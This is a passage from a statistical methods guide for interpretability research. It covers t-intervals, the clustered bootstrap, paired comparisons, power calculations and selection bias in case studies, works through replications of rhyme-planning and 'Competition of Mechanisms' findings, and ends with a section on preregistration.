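With five seeds and the same standard deviation it is 2.78 × 0.03 / √5 ≈ 0.037.

The multiplier t replaces 1.96 because a few values give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, an observed standard deviation of 0.03 from three seeds is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 0.016 to 0.19. Using 1.96 with three seeds would give a half-width of 0.034, less than half the correct value. Adding two more seeds halves the interval, mainly because t falls quickly.

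A t-interval describes an average, which is not always useful. If a head forms in layer 3 under some seeds and layer 4 under others, an average such as 3.5 does not correspond to a layer in any model.

The spread across seeds also doesn't measure how much the score depends on the choice of prompts. Similarly, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) explains that rerunning a language model on the same questions shows how much its answers vary, but not how much its score would change with other questions. If the team scores all five SAEs on the same 200 sentences, the 0.037 describes only the uncertainty about new seeds on those sentences. To cover new sentences too, the analysis has to include variation across both seeds and sentences.

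The same omission occurs when a language model does the grading, as is common for written descriptions of SAE latents. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that naive standard errors, which ignore factors such as the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions, were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that account for them. More data makes this worse, because the naive interval shrinks while the error from using one judge stays the same.

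### The bootstrap, step by step

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many prompts. It is more useful for a median, a ratio, or the number of heads above a cut-off. With 20 templates of 50 sentences each, the bootstrap procedure is as follows.

1. Calculate the statistic on the full data, and save every sentence's score along with its template.
2. Draw 20 templates at random from the 20, putting each back before drawing the next.
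3. Take all 50 sentences from each template in the draw, counting them twice if the template came up twice, and recalculate the statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
5. Sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

Drawing individual sentences in step 2 would reproduce the naive standard error of 0.063, because it ignores which sentences share a template. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) avoids the same mistake by resampling whole questions rather than individual paraphrases.

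Step 3 should repeat every decision that the data influenced. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) draws 1,000 resamples but does not reselect its attention heads in each one. Its intervals therefore apply only to those particular heads, as the paper acknowledges, and do not account for the chance that other prompts would have led to different heads. Repeating the selection can take a lot of compute, because a circuit requires a new search for each resample, whereas an average can be recomputed from saved scores.

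Choosing a direction and measuring its separation on the same data can also bias the estimate. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) measures how strongly a model's activations separate two kinds of prompt, using 16 pairs. For one model, the score was 8.37, above its own bootstrap interval of 3.64 to 7.95. According to the paper, the score is inflated because the method picks whichever direction best separates those 16 pairs. Measuring the separation on new pairs would remove this bias.

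Bootstrap intervals are also unreliable for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations of right-or-wrong scores in which nominal 95% intervals based on the normal distribution covered the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, both methods give an interval of zero width at 100%. For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 20 out of 20, the lower end of the Wilson interval is 20 / (20 + 1.96²), or 84%.

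### Comparing two methods on the same prompts

Two methods each find a circuit. When each circuit is run alone on the 1,000 sentences, circuit A has an average logit difference of 3.0 and circuit B has 2.8, each with a standard error of 0.154. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.154² + 0.154²) = 0.217, and the observed gap of 0.2 would be very weak evidence that the circuits differ.

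But both circuits ran on the same sentences, and a template that is hard for one is probably hard for the other. The researcher can remove this shared difficulty by subtracting B's score from A's on every sentence, averaging the differences within each template, and treating the 20 results as the data. The formula shows how much this helps:

SE(A − B) = √(SE²(A) + SE²(B) − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B)),

where r is the correlation between the two circuits' template averages. With r = 0.9 the standard error falls to 0.069, and the 95% interval for the gap is 0.06 to 0.34. Circuit A now looks better. With r = 0, pairing would gain nothing.

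A paired bootstrap uses the same draws for both methods, as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* does. That paper also runs interventions with a random element 12 times, averages the results before any other calculation, and does not count the repeats as extra prompts.

Combining pairing with averaging makes smaller differences between models detectable. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 percentage points to be distinguishable in an unpaired comparison of single answers. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over many answers lowers it to 2–4 points.

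### What the bars on a plot show

Arawjo writes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies that plot error bars usually plot one standard error either side of the average, often without a label. Such a bar is roughly a 68% interval, about half as wide as a 95% one. With three seeds, it is only a 58% interval (*Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*).

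Two results can differ by chance even when there is a gap between their error bars, though readers tend to treat such a gap as proof of a difference. If two independent results have equal standard errors and their one-standard-error bars just touch, their averages are two standard errors apart. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of either result, so the difference is only 1.41 times its own standard error. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 16% of the time. For independent groups of ten or more measurements, *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* gives a rule of thumb of looking for averages about three standard errors apart.

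Error bars showing 95% intervals are a conservative way to compare two results. When the bars just touch, the p-value is about 0.006, so results whose intervals overlap slightly can still differ at the usual 5% level. For paired data, separate bars of either kind are little use, and it is better to plot the gap between the results. The intervals for circuits A and B, 2.68 to 3.32 and 2.48 to 3.12, overlap for most of their length even though the interval for the gap excludes zero.

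A standard deviation is the right statistic to report when the reader cares about individual cases. If the average logit difference is 3.0, the standard deviation is 2.0, and the scores are normally distributed, GPT-2 small would give the wrong name a higher logit on about 7% of sentences. The standard error alone doesn't show how often this happens.

Someone who plans to train one SAE wants to know how that run might turn out. With five seeds, the 95% range for a single new run has a half-width of t × s × √(1 + 1/n) = 2.78 × 0.03 × √1.2 ≈ 0.091, about 2.4 times the half-width for the average. With so few seeds, a plot can show each seed's result as a dot.

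### How many prompts or seeds

Power is the probability that an experiment will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. For a paired comparison, Miller's formula for the number of independent units then reduces to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ² ≈ 7.85 × s² / δ²,

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. In Miller's example, detecting a gap of 3 percentage points between two models takes 969 questions.

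For circuits A and B the independent unit is the template. Each circuit's template averages have a standard deviation of 0.69. The two circuits' averages are correlated at r = 0.9, so their differences have a standard deviation of only 0.31. Detecting a gap of 0.2 logits takes 19 templates, and detecting a gap of 0.1 takes 74. Both numbers should be a couple higher, because the formula uses normal multipliers instead of t. If each circuit were tested on its own templates, detecting the 0.1 gap would take about 740 per circuit.

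Seeds are usually unpaired, because seed 1 of one method has nothing in common with seed 1 of another. If both methods have a standard deviation of 0.03 across seeds, these are the differences that a t-test would detect 80% of the time.

| Seeds per method | Detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.05 |
| 17 | 0.03 |

So a comparison with three seeds that finds "no significant difference" rules out very little. The standard deviations have to come from earlier work or a pilot, and pilots can also be too small. When Qiu used six source questions to predict how much clustering would widen the spread of scores, most errors fell between −38% and +20%. With 15 questions, most fell between −11% and +16%. For designs that the formulas do not fit, researchers can simulate the experiment, for example with the software package *evalci* (2026).

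All of this requires fixing the sample size in advance. A researcher who looks at the interval after every 100 sentences, and stops once it supports the claim, gets many chances to be lucky, and the 95% no longer holds. Asiaee suggests a confidence sequence instead, a series of intervals that has a 95% chance of containing the true value at every sample size at once. The simplest kind is costly. At 2,000 sentences its half-width is 0.070 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.030 for the matching interval with a fixed sample size. A version that adapts to the variance of the scores does much better, with a half-width of about 0.005 for circuits on the indirect-object task. It needed 357 sentences to establish that patching in a 13-head circuit recovers at least 95% of the original behaviour on average. (Testing many heads at once requires a further correction for multiple comparisons.)

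### Choices that sampling leaves out

Every interval so far is calculated for one fixed analysis. Yu and Kumbier (2019), in *Veridical Data Science*, argue that a conclusion should also be stable under other reasonable choices of data and method. They propose a perturbation interval to measure this. The researcher lists the alternatives and justifies each one, discards any that fail a check on predictive accuracy, and calculates the result for every remaining combination of data and method. The researcher then reports the spread of the results, for example from the 10th to the 90th percentile. If only the bootstrap sample varies, this is an ordinary bootstrap interval.

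A patching study might try three counterfactual inputs, two ways of scoring recovery, and both the mean and the median, which makes 12 analyses. If a head's score stays between 0.2 and 0.3 in all of them, the choice of analysis hardly matters. If it drops to zero for one counterfactual input, the result may be unstable, or that input may test something else, as with the head that tracks only position. The interval should therefore include only analyses that address the same question.

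Whether a result is stable across scoring methods can depend on the experimental conditions. In Asiaee's digit classifier experiment, three ways of scoring agreement between the networks gave overlapping intervals when the interventions were gentle. When each swap affected half the units, one method gave 67% agreement and another gave 58%, and their intervals did not overlap.

Researchers could abuse perturbation intervals by listing only alternative analyses they expect to agree. Yu and Kumbier accept that the choice of alternatives is subjective, but say the same is true of the probability models behind ordinary intervals. They want researchers to write down the reasons for their choices so that reviewers can dispute them. Even with good reasons, a perturbation interval over 12 analyses has no 95% coverage guarantee, because the analyses are not a random sample.

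## Choosing examples and replicating case studies

A confidence interval requires a sample, but many interpretability papers instead present a case study, which closely examines one prompt or a handful. A case study can establish that a mechanism occurs at least once. If overwriting one head's output in GPT-2 small changes the answer from "Mary" to "John" in one sentence, then the model has a route from that head to the answer for that sentence, whatever tests on other sentences show. One sound case can also refute a claim that something never happens. But a case study can't show how often the mechanism operates, because the researcher chose the sentence, often after looking at many others.

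### How selection gets in

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, present a series of case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from these successes. They call these cases existence proofs and, taken together, "a biased sample". Without that disclosure, readers might assume that the method nearly always works.

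Choosing prompts that a method explains well may also make published mechanisms look simpler than typical ones, because the model's computation is probably simplest on those prompts.

Researchers can select settings as well as prompts. In steering, for example, a researcher adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to influence its output, and has to decide how strongly to apply it. Suppose steering has no effect and the target rhyme appears by chance in 5% of lines. If the researcher samples 20 lines at each of eight strengths, the chance of seeing the rhyme in at least three lines is about 7.5% at any one strength, and 1 − 0.925⁸, or about 46%, at one or more of the eight. In that case, a paper that reported only the best strength would show the rhyme in at least 15% of lines, three times the true rate. Choosing the strength on one set of poems and reporting the result on another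 removes this bias.

### One neuron, three meanings

Labelling a neuron or latent by the texts that activate it most strongly is another kind of selection. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how misleading this can be in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, those that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia passages, the top ones began with a date and described an event. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Anyone who had searched only one of these collections would have found a clear, convincing label for the neuron, but the label would have depended on which collection they searched.

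To see whether neuron 221 was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set held the sentences that most activated a neuron or ten random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from randomly chosen neurons (80%) and in 4 of the 29 sets of random sentences (14%). Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text. That average seems to rest on few neurons. Only five of the 25 sets came from Quora, one of the four collections, so the annotators can have compared at most five neurons on all four.

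The 14% matters for anyone who browses latents for a good example. If 14% of meaningless sets look meaningful, someone who looks through ten meaningless sets has a 78% chance (1 − 0.86¹⁰) of finding at least one that looks meaningful.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection of text occupies its own region of the activation space, and neighbouring sentences tend to share a topic. The sentences furthest along any direction often come from one neighbourhood and resemble each other, whether or not the model uses that direction for anything. (Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did.)

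These neurons are from an old model, but researchers also label SAE latents by their top examples, so the same risk applies. Ten sentences out of 164,246 are the top 0.006%, so they show little about what a latent responds to when it activates at ordinary strengths. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend searching several datasets. It also helps to read texts sampled from the latent's whole activation range, including weak activations.

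### Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Several groups have tried to replicate one of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies, on how a model that writes one word at a time manages to rhyme. The model could improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or it could plan, choosing the last word first and writing the line to lead up to it.

The researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They examined the computation with a transcoder that had 30 million latents. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that learns to imitate the step in each layer that processes each position in the text separately, using only a few latents at once. For a single prompt, the researchers could then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents influenced other latents and the final output.

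In this graph, latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline, the token that ends the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. The researchers tested this by suppressing both latents and injecting one for "green", taken from another poem. They intervened on one token at a time and measured the probability of a different last word, which changed only when they intervened at the newline. Suppressing "rabbit" alone also changed the middle of the second line, so that it led naturally to "habit". Improvisation would not explain this change, because an improvising model does not select the last word until it reaches the end of the line.

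The evidence for this poem is strong. The researchers sampled 500 lines per experiment to estimate how often each last word appeared. Because those lines all continue the same couplet, they make the estimates for it precise but provide no evidence about other couplets.

The broader test used a random sample of 25 poems. The researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into each and found that Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. They do not say how many lines they sampled per poem. The 70% cannot be a count of poems, since 70% of 25 is 17.5. It might be 35 out of 50, with one line for each word in each poem, or an average over many more lines.

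If the 70% came from 25 independent trials, the 95% Wilson interval would be

(0.70 + 1.96²/50 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/25 + 1.96²/2,500)) / (1 + 1.96²/25),

or about 50% to 84%. Fifty independent trials would give 56% to 81%, but two injections into the same poem are not independent, so the wider interval is the safer guide. Either interval covers new poems only. With two injected words, the experiment offers very little information about how other words would do.

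The paper also leaves some doubt about what counted as a success. It prints eight lines as examples of successful injection, and one of the lines for "rabbit" ends "like a timid hare". Either the researchers accepted a near-synonym or the line should not be among the successes.

The 70% measures how often an injected word takes over the line, not how often Claude plans. A better guide to how often Claude plans unprompted is a note in which Lindsey and colleagues report finding latents for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may have missed the relevant latents in the other half, or that Claude may not always plan. Their evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't say how many poems they investigated.

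### A stress test on smaller models

Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun this study, because both the model and the transcoder are proprietary. Jacopin (*Planning or Improvisation?*, 2026) instead tried the position experiment on seven pairings of an open model with an open transcoder, using four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin split the original finding into three claims that could each hold or fail separately.

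| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The intervention works at only one position | Inject a word's latent at each token in turn, at eight strengths | Held in all seven pairings |
| That position is the newline | The same experiment | Never. The peak was at the last token of the prompt in six pairings and one token earlier in the seventh |
| The newline carries latents for the planned word | Classify every active latent by the words it promotes | Such latents were no more common at newlines than at other positions |

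The first claim is weak evidence of planning by itself. These prompts were poems that stopped just before the final rhyme, so the model predicts the rhyming word at the last token. A latent that promotes "around" will have the most influence there, even in a model that improvises.

Jacopin also reanalysed 444 combinations of a poem and an injected word, using three transcoders. The intervention had a detectable effect in 247 of them, and in all 247 the effect was largest at the last token. This result is less conclusive than it looks, because it excludes the 197 combinations with no detectable effect, and because the injected word reached a probability of 10% or more in only 28 of the 444. The combinations also came from just four poems per transcoder. They are good evidence that the newline did not matter in those poems, but much weaker evidence about poems in general.

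One objection is that a model with only one word left to write has nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the prompts at the end of the third line, so that the model had to write the whole fourth line, and injected the word at that newline. Over 36 runs and 8,640 lines, the injection had a strong but brief effect. In one pairing with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme did not change. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still rhymes with the "about" in the prompt.

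This experiment also shows how the choice of score can create a false success. Jacopin planned to count a line as redirected if its last word rhymed with the injected word. By that count, steering raised the number of redirected lines from 21 to 38 out of 720. But some lines repeated "around" at the end. Among lines without the injected word, the number fell from 17 to 0. Jacopin chose this stricter count after seeing the data and labels it exploratory, but neither count gives the planning hypothesis much support.

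The other tests depend on finding the right transcoder latents. The last test avoids this by using activation patching on Gemma 2 2B. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, which set the rhyme for the fourth. Copying the newline's activations at every layer from one poem to the other should transfer any plan stored there. The model switched to the other rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines (0.9%) with the patch and 4 of 1,260 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). The lines came from only seven pairings of poems, so 1,260 overstates the independent evidence.

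Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition and not a refutation, which is right for two reasons. First, Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is two to three orders of magnitude larger than these models, and planning may appear only in larger models. Second, the two studies searched for latents differently. Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from a finished line to the latents that had influenced it. No tool for doing this existed for the open transcoders at a scale Jacopin could run, so Jacopin searched for latents that directly promote a rhyming word. This search readily finds latents that produce a word but can miss latents that represent a plan to produce it later. The patching test doesn't have this weakness, but it covers only one small model.

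Missing details in the original made the comparison harder. Lindsey and colleagues do not report how strongly they steered in the position experiment, so Jacopin had to try eight strengths from 0.5 to 100, and the best one ranged from 1 to 25 depending on the pairing. The choice of latent mattered even more. In one pairing, injecting a different latent changed the effect from 3.5 times the baseline probability to 33,860 times, although the resulting probability was still under 1%. A replicator who doesn't know the original settings has to search the whole range, because a null result may only mean that the settings were wrong.

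### Planning in other open models

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found planning in open models, using transcoders on the Qwen3 family from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count an internal representation of a future word as a plan only if it causes the model to write that word (forward planning) and shapes the words before it (backward planning).

Hanna and Ameisen's clearest case is a choice between "a" and "an". To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", the model has to anticipate the word "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the smallest models always chose "a". Hanna and Ameisen used a fixed rule to pick out latents for the planned word, which leaves less room for selection bias than picking by eye. Setting those latents to zero made "an" less likely where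 the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had been wrong. Both changes had little effect when the right answer was "a", which is the more common article and the one the models are biased towards anyway.

Results on rhyming couplets are mixed. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the latents for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another, choosing the amounts by manual search. The two largest models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60% for the largest. They then removed the couplet's last word and had the steered model supply it again. The model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after a line written without steering as after one written with it, so the changes steering made to the middle of the line did not prepare for the new ending.

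This only partly counters the stress test. Jacopin says that Hanna and Ameisen reproduced rhyme planning, a stronger claim than their own conclusion that even large models seldom plan far ahead in couplets. Their positive results also come mostly from models larger than any Jacopin tested.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models and concluded, more generously, that planning is universal from one billion parameters upwards. They computed the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added it to the activations at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. But that word sets the rhyme, so changing its activations may do little more than give the model a different word to rhyme with. Adding the difference at the newline had a pronounced effect only in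 Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. For each model and pair of rhymes, Maar and colleagues used the layer and position with the largest intended effect, so their steering rates are best cases.

Their better evidence for planning comes from deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then letting the model fill in the ending. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, which suggests that the second line had been leading towards it. Hanna and Ameisen instead kept the first line and compared lines written with and without steering. The disagreement over whether small models plan is therefore partly about which of these tests a model must pass to count as planning.

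*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested the newline directly by patching 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the newline's activations at the most effective layer switched the rhyme in 63% of lines. No other model showed a clear effect, including Llama 3.1 70B, so size alone does not explain the difference. Linear probes could still decode the coming rhyme from the newline in the largest model of each family, including those where patching had no clear effect.

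The 63% comes from 100 lines, 20 for each of five pairs of prompts, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Treating the lines as independent would give an interval of 53% to 72%. Ma and Rui instead resampled whole pairs and report 48% to 78%. With only five pairs, even this interval is probably too narrow, for the reason Qiu found when templates were scarce.

| Study | Models | What happened to the rhyme | Poems or prompts behind it |
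|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Injected word ended 70% of lines | 25 poems, two words |
| Jacopin | Four, up to 2.6 billion parameters | No redirection from the newline | One to four poems per pairing, seven pairings of poems for patching |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, up to 14 billion | New rhyme up to about 40% of the time, with little preparation for it | Couplets the model had rhymed correctly |
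| Maar and colleagues | 23, up to 32 billion | Pronounced newline effect in two models | 20 pairs of rhymes |
| Ma and Rui | 14, up to 70 billion | Newline effect of 63% in one model, near zero in the rest | Five pairs of prompts |

The original existence claim has held up well, since two groups using different interventions found that the newline controls the rhyme in Gemma 3 27B, a model unrelated to Claude. But most of the models tested do not store their rhymes at the newline, so the claim does not hold for language models in general. These studies also can't show how common the behavior is across language models, because the researchers tested whichever open models were available.

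### Two explanations of the same task

Another dispute concerns networks small enough to study in full. Researchers trained them on group composition, the task of combining two operations and naming the result. For example, if the operations are all the ways of reordering five objects, the network must name the single reordering that equals one followed by another.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that networks consistently learn an algorithm based on representation theory, the branch of mathematics that represents operations as matrices, so that combining operations becomes multiplying matrices. They supported this by examining the weights and using ablation, which removes parts of the network to see what fails. Stander and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), offered a rival account based on cosets. A coset is a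 set of operations obtained by combining one fixed operation with every member of a smaller group inside the larger one. For instance, all the reorderings that move the first object to third place form a coset. A network could narrow down the answer by working out which cosets contain it.

Both papers passed peer review. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu and colleagues then showed that both explanations left much of the networks' internal structure unexplained, and proposed one that incorporates it. Lan and colleagues think the two earlier explanations were each partly correct, but that nobody could compare them directly because the experiments used different methods. Chughtai and colleagues' ablations had agreed with their explanation, which shows that an incomplete explanation can pass the tests its proposers choose.

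Wu and colleagues tested their explanation with compact proofs, which use the explanation to derive a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy with less computation than running every possible input. An explanation that leaves out important structure gives a poor guarantee or none. The proofs strongly supported the explanation for a large fraction of the networks. The researchers re-examined the networks where the proofs failed and found that many did not fit the explanation. This result is more informative than a single well-understood network because it shows that the explanation covers many networks but not all.

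### Reproducing "Competition of Mechanisms"

Even a case study with thousands of prompts can depend on selection if most of the prompts are of one kind. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu et al., 2024) studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google". The paper reported that a few attention heads largely determine which answer the model gives, in both GPT-2 small and the larger Pythia 6.9B.

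*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) began with the original data and code. The original paper stated that its prompts included only facts the model completes correctly when there is no contradiction. This was true of 9,137 of the 10,000 Pythia prompts, but only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 small prompts. After applying the stated filter, Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed the main findings on both models. In GPT-2 small, multiplying two heads' attention to the false answer by five raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%.

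They then sorted the prompts by subject. More than half concerned cars or computing, and nearly all of these asked which company made a product. The product's name usually began with the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". Changing the two heads made the model give the true answer more than half the time in only three subjects: cars, computing, and internet and telecoms. In every other subject, the model still mostly copied the false answer. The overall success rate therefore averages over an unusual mix of subjects, and a different mix would give a different rate.

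The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small gave true answers about 50% of the time without any change to its heads. The two sets of prompts were not identical, but that is unlikely to explain such a large rise from 5%. The original format had encouraged copying by giving the model a sentence to repeat.

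On Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, the specialised heads were much harder to find. Disabling the main copying head, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues leave open whether Llama spreads the mechanism over more heads or whether the method for finding heads works poorly on it. Replications on a different model often leave this ambiguity, because the method may fail on the new model even when the mechanism is there.

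### What to report

To avoid cherry-picking, Lan and colleagues recommend testing on random or complete slices of data and reporting negative cases. A case study that follows this advice reports the sampling rule, the number of cases tried, the failures and a random sample. The table applies this to the 25-poem test.

| Report | What Lindsey and colleagues gave | What would complete it |
|---|---|---|
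| Sampling rule | A random sample of poems | The collection they drew from, and why they chose "rabbit" and "green" |
| Number tried | 25 poems | Lines per poem, and the number of poems behind "about half" |
| Failures | An overall failure rate of 30% | Rates for each word and poem, with some failed lines |
| Random sample | Selected successes | Lines from poems drawn at random, whatever the outcome |

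The number of prompts tried matters because readers can't calculate a confidence interval from a success rate alone. A method that explained "about a quarter" of prompts might have explained 5 out of 20, which gives a 95% interval of 11% to 47%, or 25 out of 100, which gives 18% to 34%.

The researcher needs to define success before counting failures, and should do so before looking at the cases. If success is a matter of judgement, the judge should not know which cases are real, as in the BERT study. Describing each failure is also useful, because the failures may all have something in common, such as a subject area or a kind of sentence. If they do, the researcher can narrow the claim to the cases where the mechanism operates.

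Chosen examples are often the clearest way to explain a mechanism, so a paper can work through its best case in the main text and print 20 randomly drawn cases in an appendix. Twenty cases are enough to reveal a method that usually fails, but even 20 successes out of 20 would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 16%.

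## Preregistering predictions before the confirming run

Preregistration means recording the predictions, planned analysis and pass criteria before seeing the data that will test them. Interpretability researchers have a particular reason to do this, because a language model has so many parts that some will look important by chance.

Suppose none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small is involved in some behaviour. If a researcher patches all of them and keeps those whose scores are significant at the 5% level, about seven will qualify by chance. Trying three metrics and two counterfactual inputs makes 864 comparisons, with about 43 false positives. If the heads' scores are independent, the highest of the 144 will on average be about 2.6 standard errors above zero, which would be convincing if the researcher had tested only that head.

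Picking an attention head because its scores were high is a fine way to find a hypothesis, but the researcher can't then use the same scores to test it. Corrections for multiple comparisons help if the researcher knows how many comparisons there were, but that number is often unclear. Someone who reports the mean, but would have switched to the median if the mean had been disappointing, has run only one analysis but still chosen it based on the data. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths.

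Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran a simulation to see how much a researcher's choices can change a result. The experiment tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number sway an estimate. Across 2,430 versions, which differed in the model, the system prompt, the handling of outliers and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong reverse anchoring, and a selective author could have published either. A patching study involves the same kinds of choices.

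Machine learning researchers already hold out test data, which solves part of the problem. But they can still choose the metric, the pass mark or the exclusions after seeing the results on that data.

### The procedure

1. Explore freely. Look at any layer, head, prompt or metric, and keep a record of what was tried.
2. Freeze a plan. It states the hypothesis, the data that will test it, the metric, the pass mark, the rules for excluding data, and what result would count against the hypothesis.
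3. Store the plan somewhere that gives it a date the researcher can't change.
4. Run the confirming experiment once, with analysis code written beforehand.
5. Report every registered outcome, including the failures, and list each departure from the plan with its date and reason. Label everything else exploratory.

A researcher who wants to check results as they come in can preregister a method designed for that, such as the confidence sequences Asiaee recommends, instead of a single fixed run.

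Here is an invented example. While exploring 300 sentences like the one about Mary and John, a researcher notices that head 6 of layer 8 restores 0.18 of the logit difference. The head seems to signal whether the repeated name came first or second. The researcher freezes this plan:

| Item | Frozen choice |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The head helps to pick the recipient by signalling the position of the repeated name |
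| Data | 40 new templates with 25 sets of names each |
| Metric | Denoising score, averaged within each template |
| Prediction A | If the altered sentence changes the position, the whole 95% interval is above 0.10 |
| Prediction B | If the altered sentence swaps the names but keeps the position, the whole interval is below 0.05 |
| Exclusions | Sentences where the full model's logit difference is below 1. If these exceed 10%, there is no verdict |

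The 0.10 threshold reflects a judgement that a head restoring less than a tenth of the difference isn't worth naming. If the head's true score were 0.15 and the template averages had a standard deviation of 0.09, the head would pass A about nine times in ten.

For prediction A, the 40 template averages have a mean of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.09. The half-width of the interval is 2.02 × 0.09 / √40 ≈ 0.03, so the interval runs from 0.11 to 0.17 and the prediction passes. The score dropped from 0.18, as expected when the researcher chose the head for its high score. Prediction B fails, with a mean of 0.07 and an interval from 0.04 to 0.10.

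So the head matters on new sentences, but it carries something besides position, and the proposed label is wrong or incomplete. Without a pass mark, the researcher could easily have described 0.07 as "close to zero" and kept the label. If the researcher later finds a typo in one template, they still report the registered result on all 40 templates and add the result for the other 39, marked as an extra analysis.

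### Earlier attempts

Medicine adopted registration first. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries. Psychologists adopted preregistration after a series of failed replications. In a large 2015 project that Vaccaro cites, 97% of the original studies had significant results but only 36% of the replications did. Preregistered studies in these fields tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with registration limiting selective reporting, although researchers may also register different kinds of study from those they leave unregistered.

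Some journals go further and offer registered reports. Reviewers assess the plan before there are any results, and the journal commits to publishing the study however it turns out. Workshops at NeurIPS tried this for machine learning in 2020 and 2021. Authors submitted proposals without results and ran their experiments after the proposals were accepted. In 2023 Hofman and colleagues proposed a short registration template for predictive modelling, citing concerns about accidental reuse of test data and decisions that researchers make after seeing results.

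### Preregistered interpretability studies

Several interpretability studies from 2026 registered numerical predictions. Bugaud (*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*) tested a claim about simple recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Li and Sreedhar (*Natural Ungrokking*) studied small language models that learn a grammatical rule and then lose it. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*) asked where models decide to write a plus or a minus sign in mathematics, and whether intervening there changes the sign. Chen (*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*) examined the automatic scores that researchers use to judge descriptions of SAE latents.

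| Study | What the researchers fixed in advance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bugaud | Thresholds for 15 candidate hypotheses | 13 rejected |
| Li and Sreedhar | 42 predictions about training, internal measurements and edited data | 22 passed, 12 failed, 8 unscoreable |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Six predictions for each of five models | 23 passed, 5 near-misses, 1 miss, 1 not scored |
| Chen | Decision rules for each of several tests | Mixed, with some effects "not shown" or "not resolved" |

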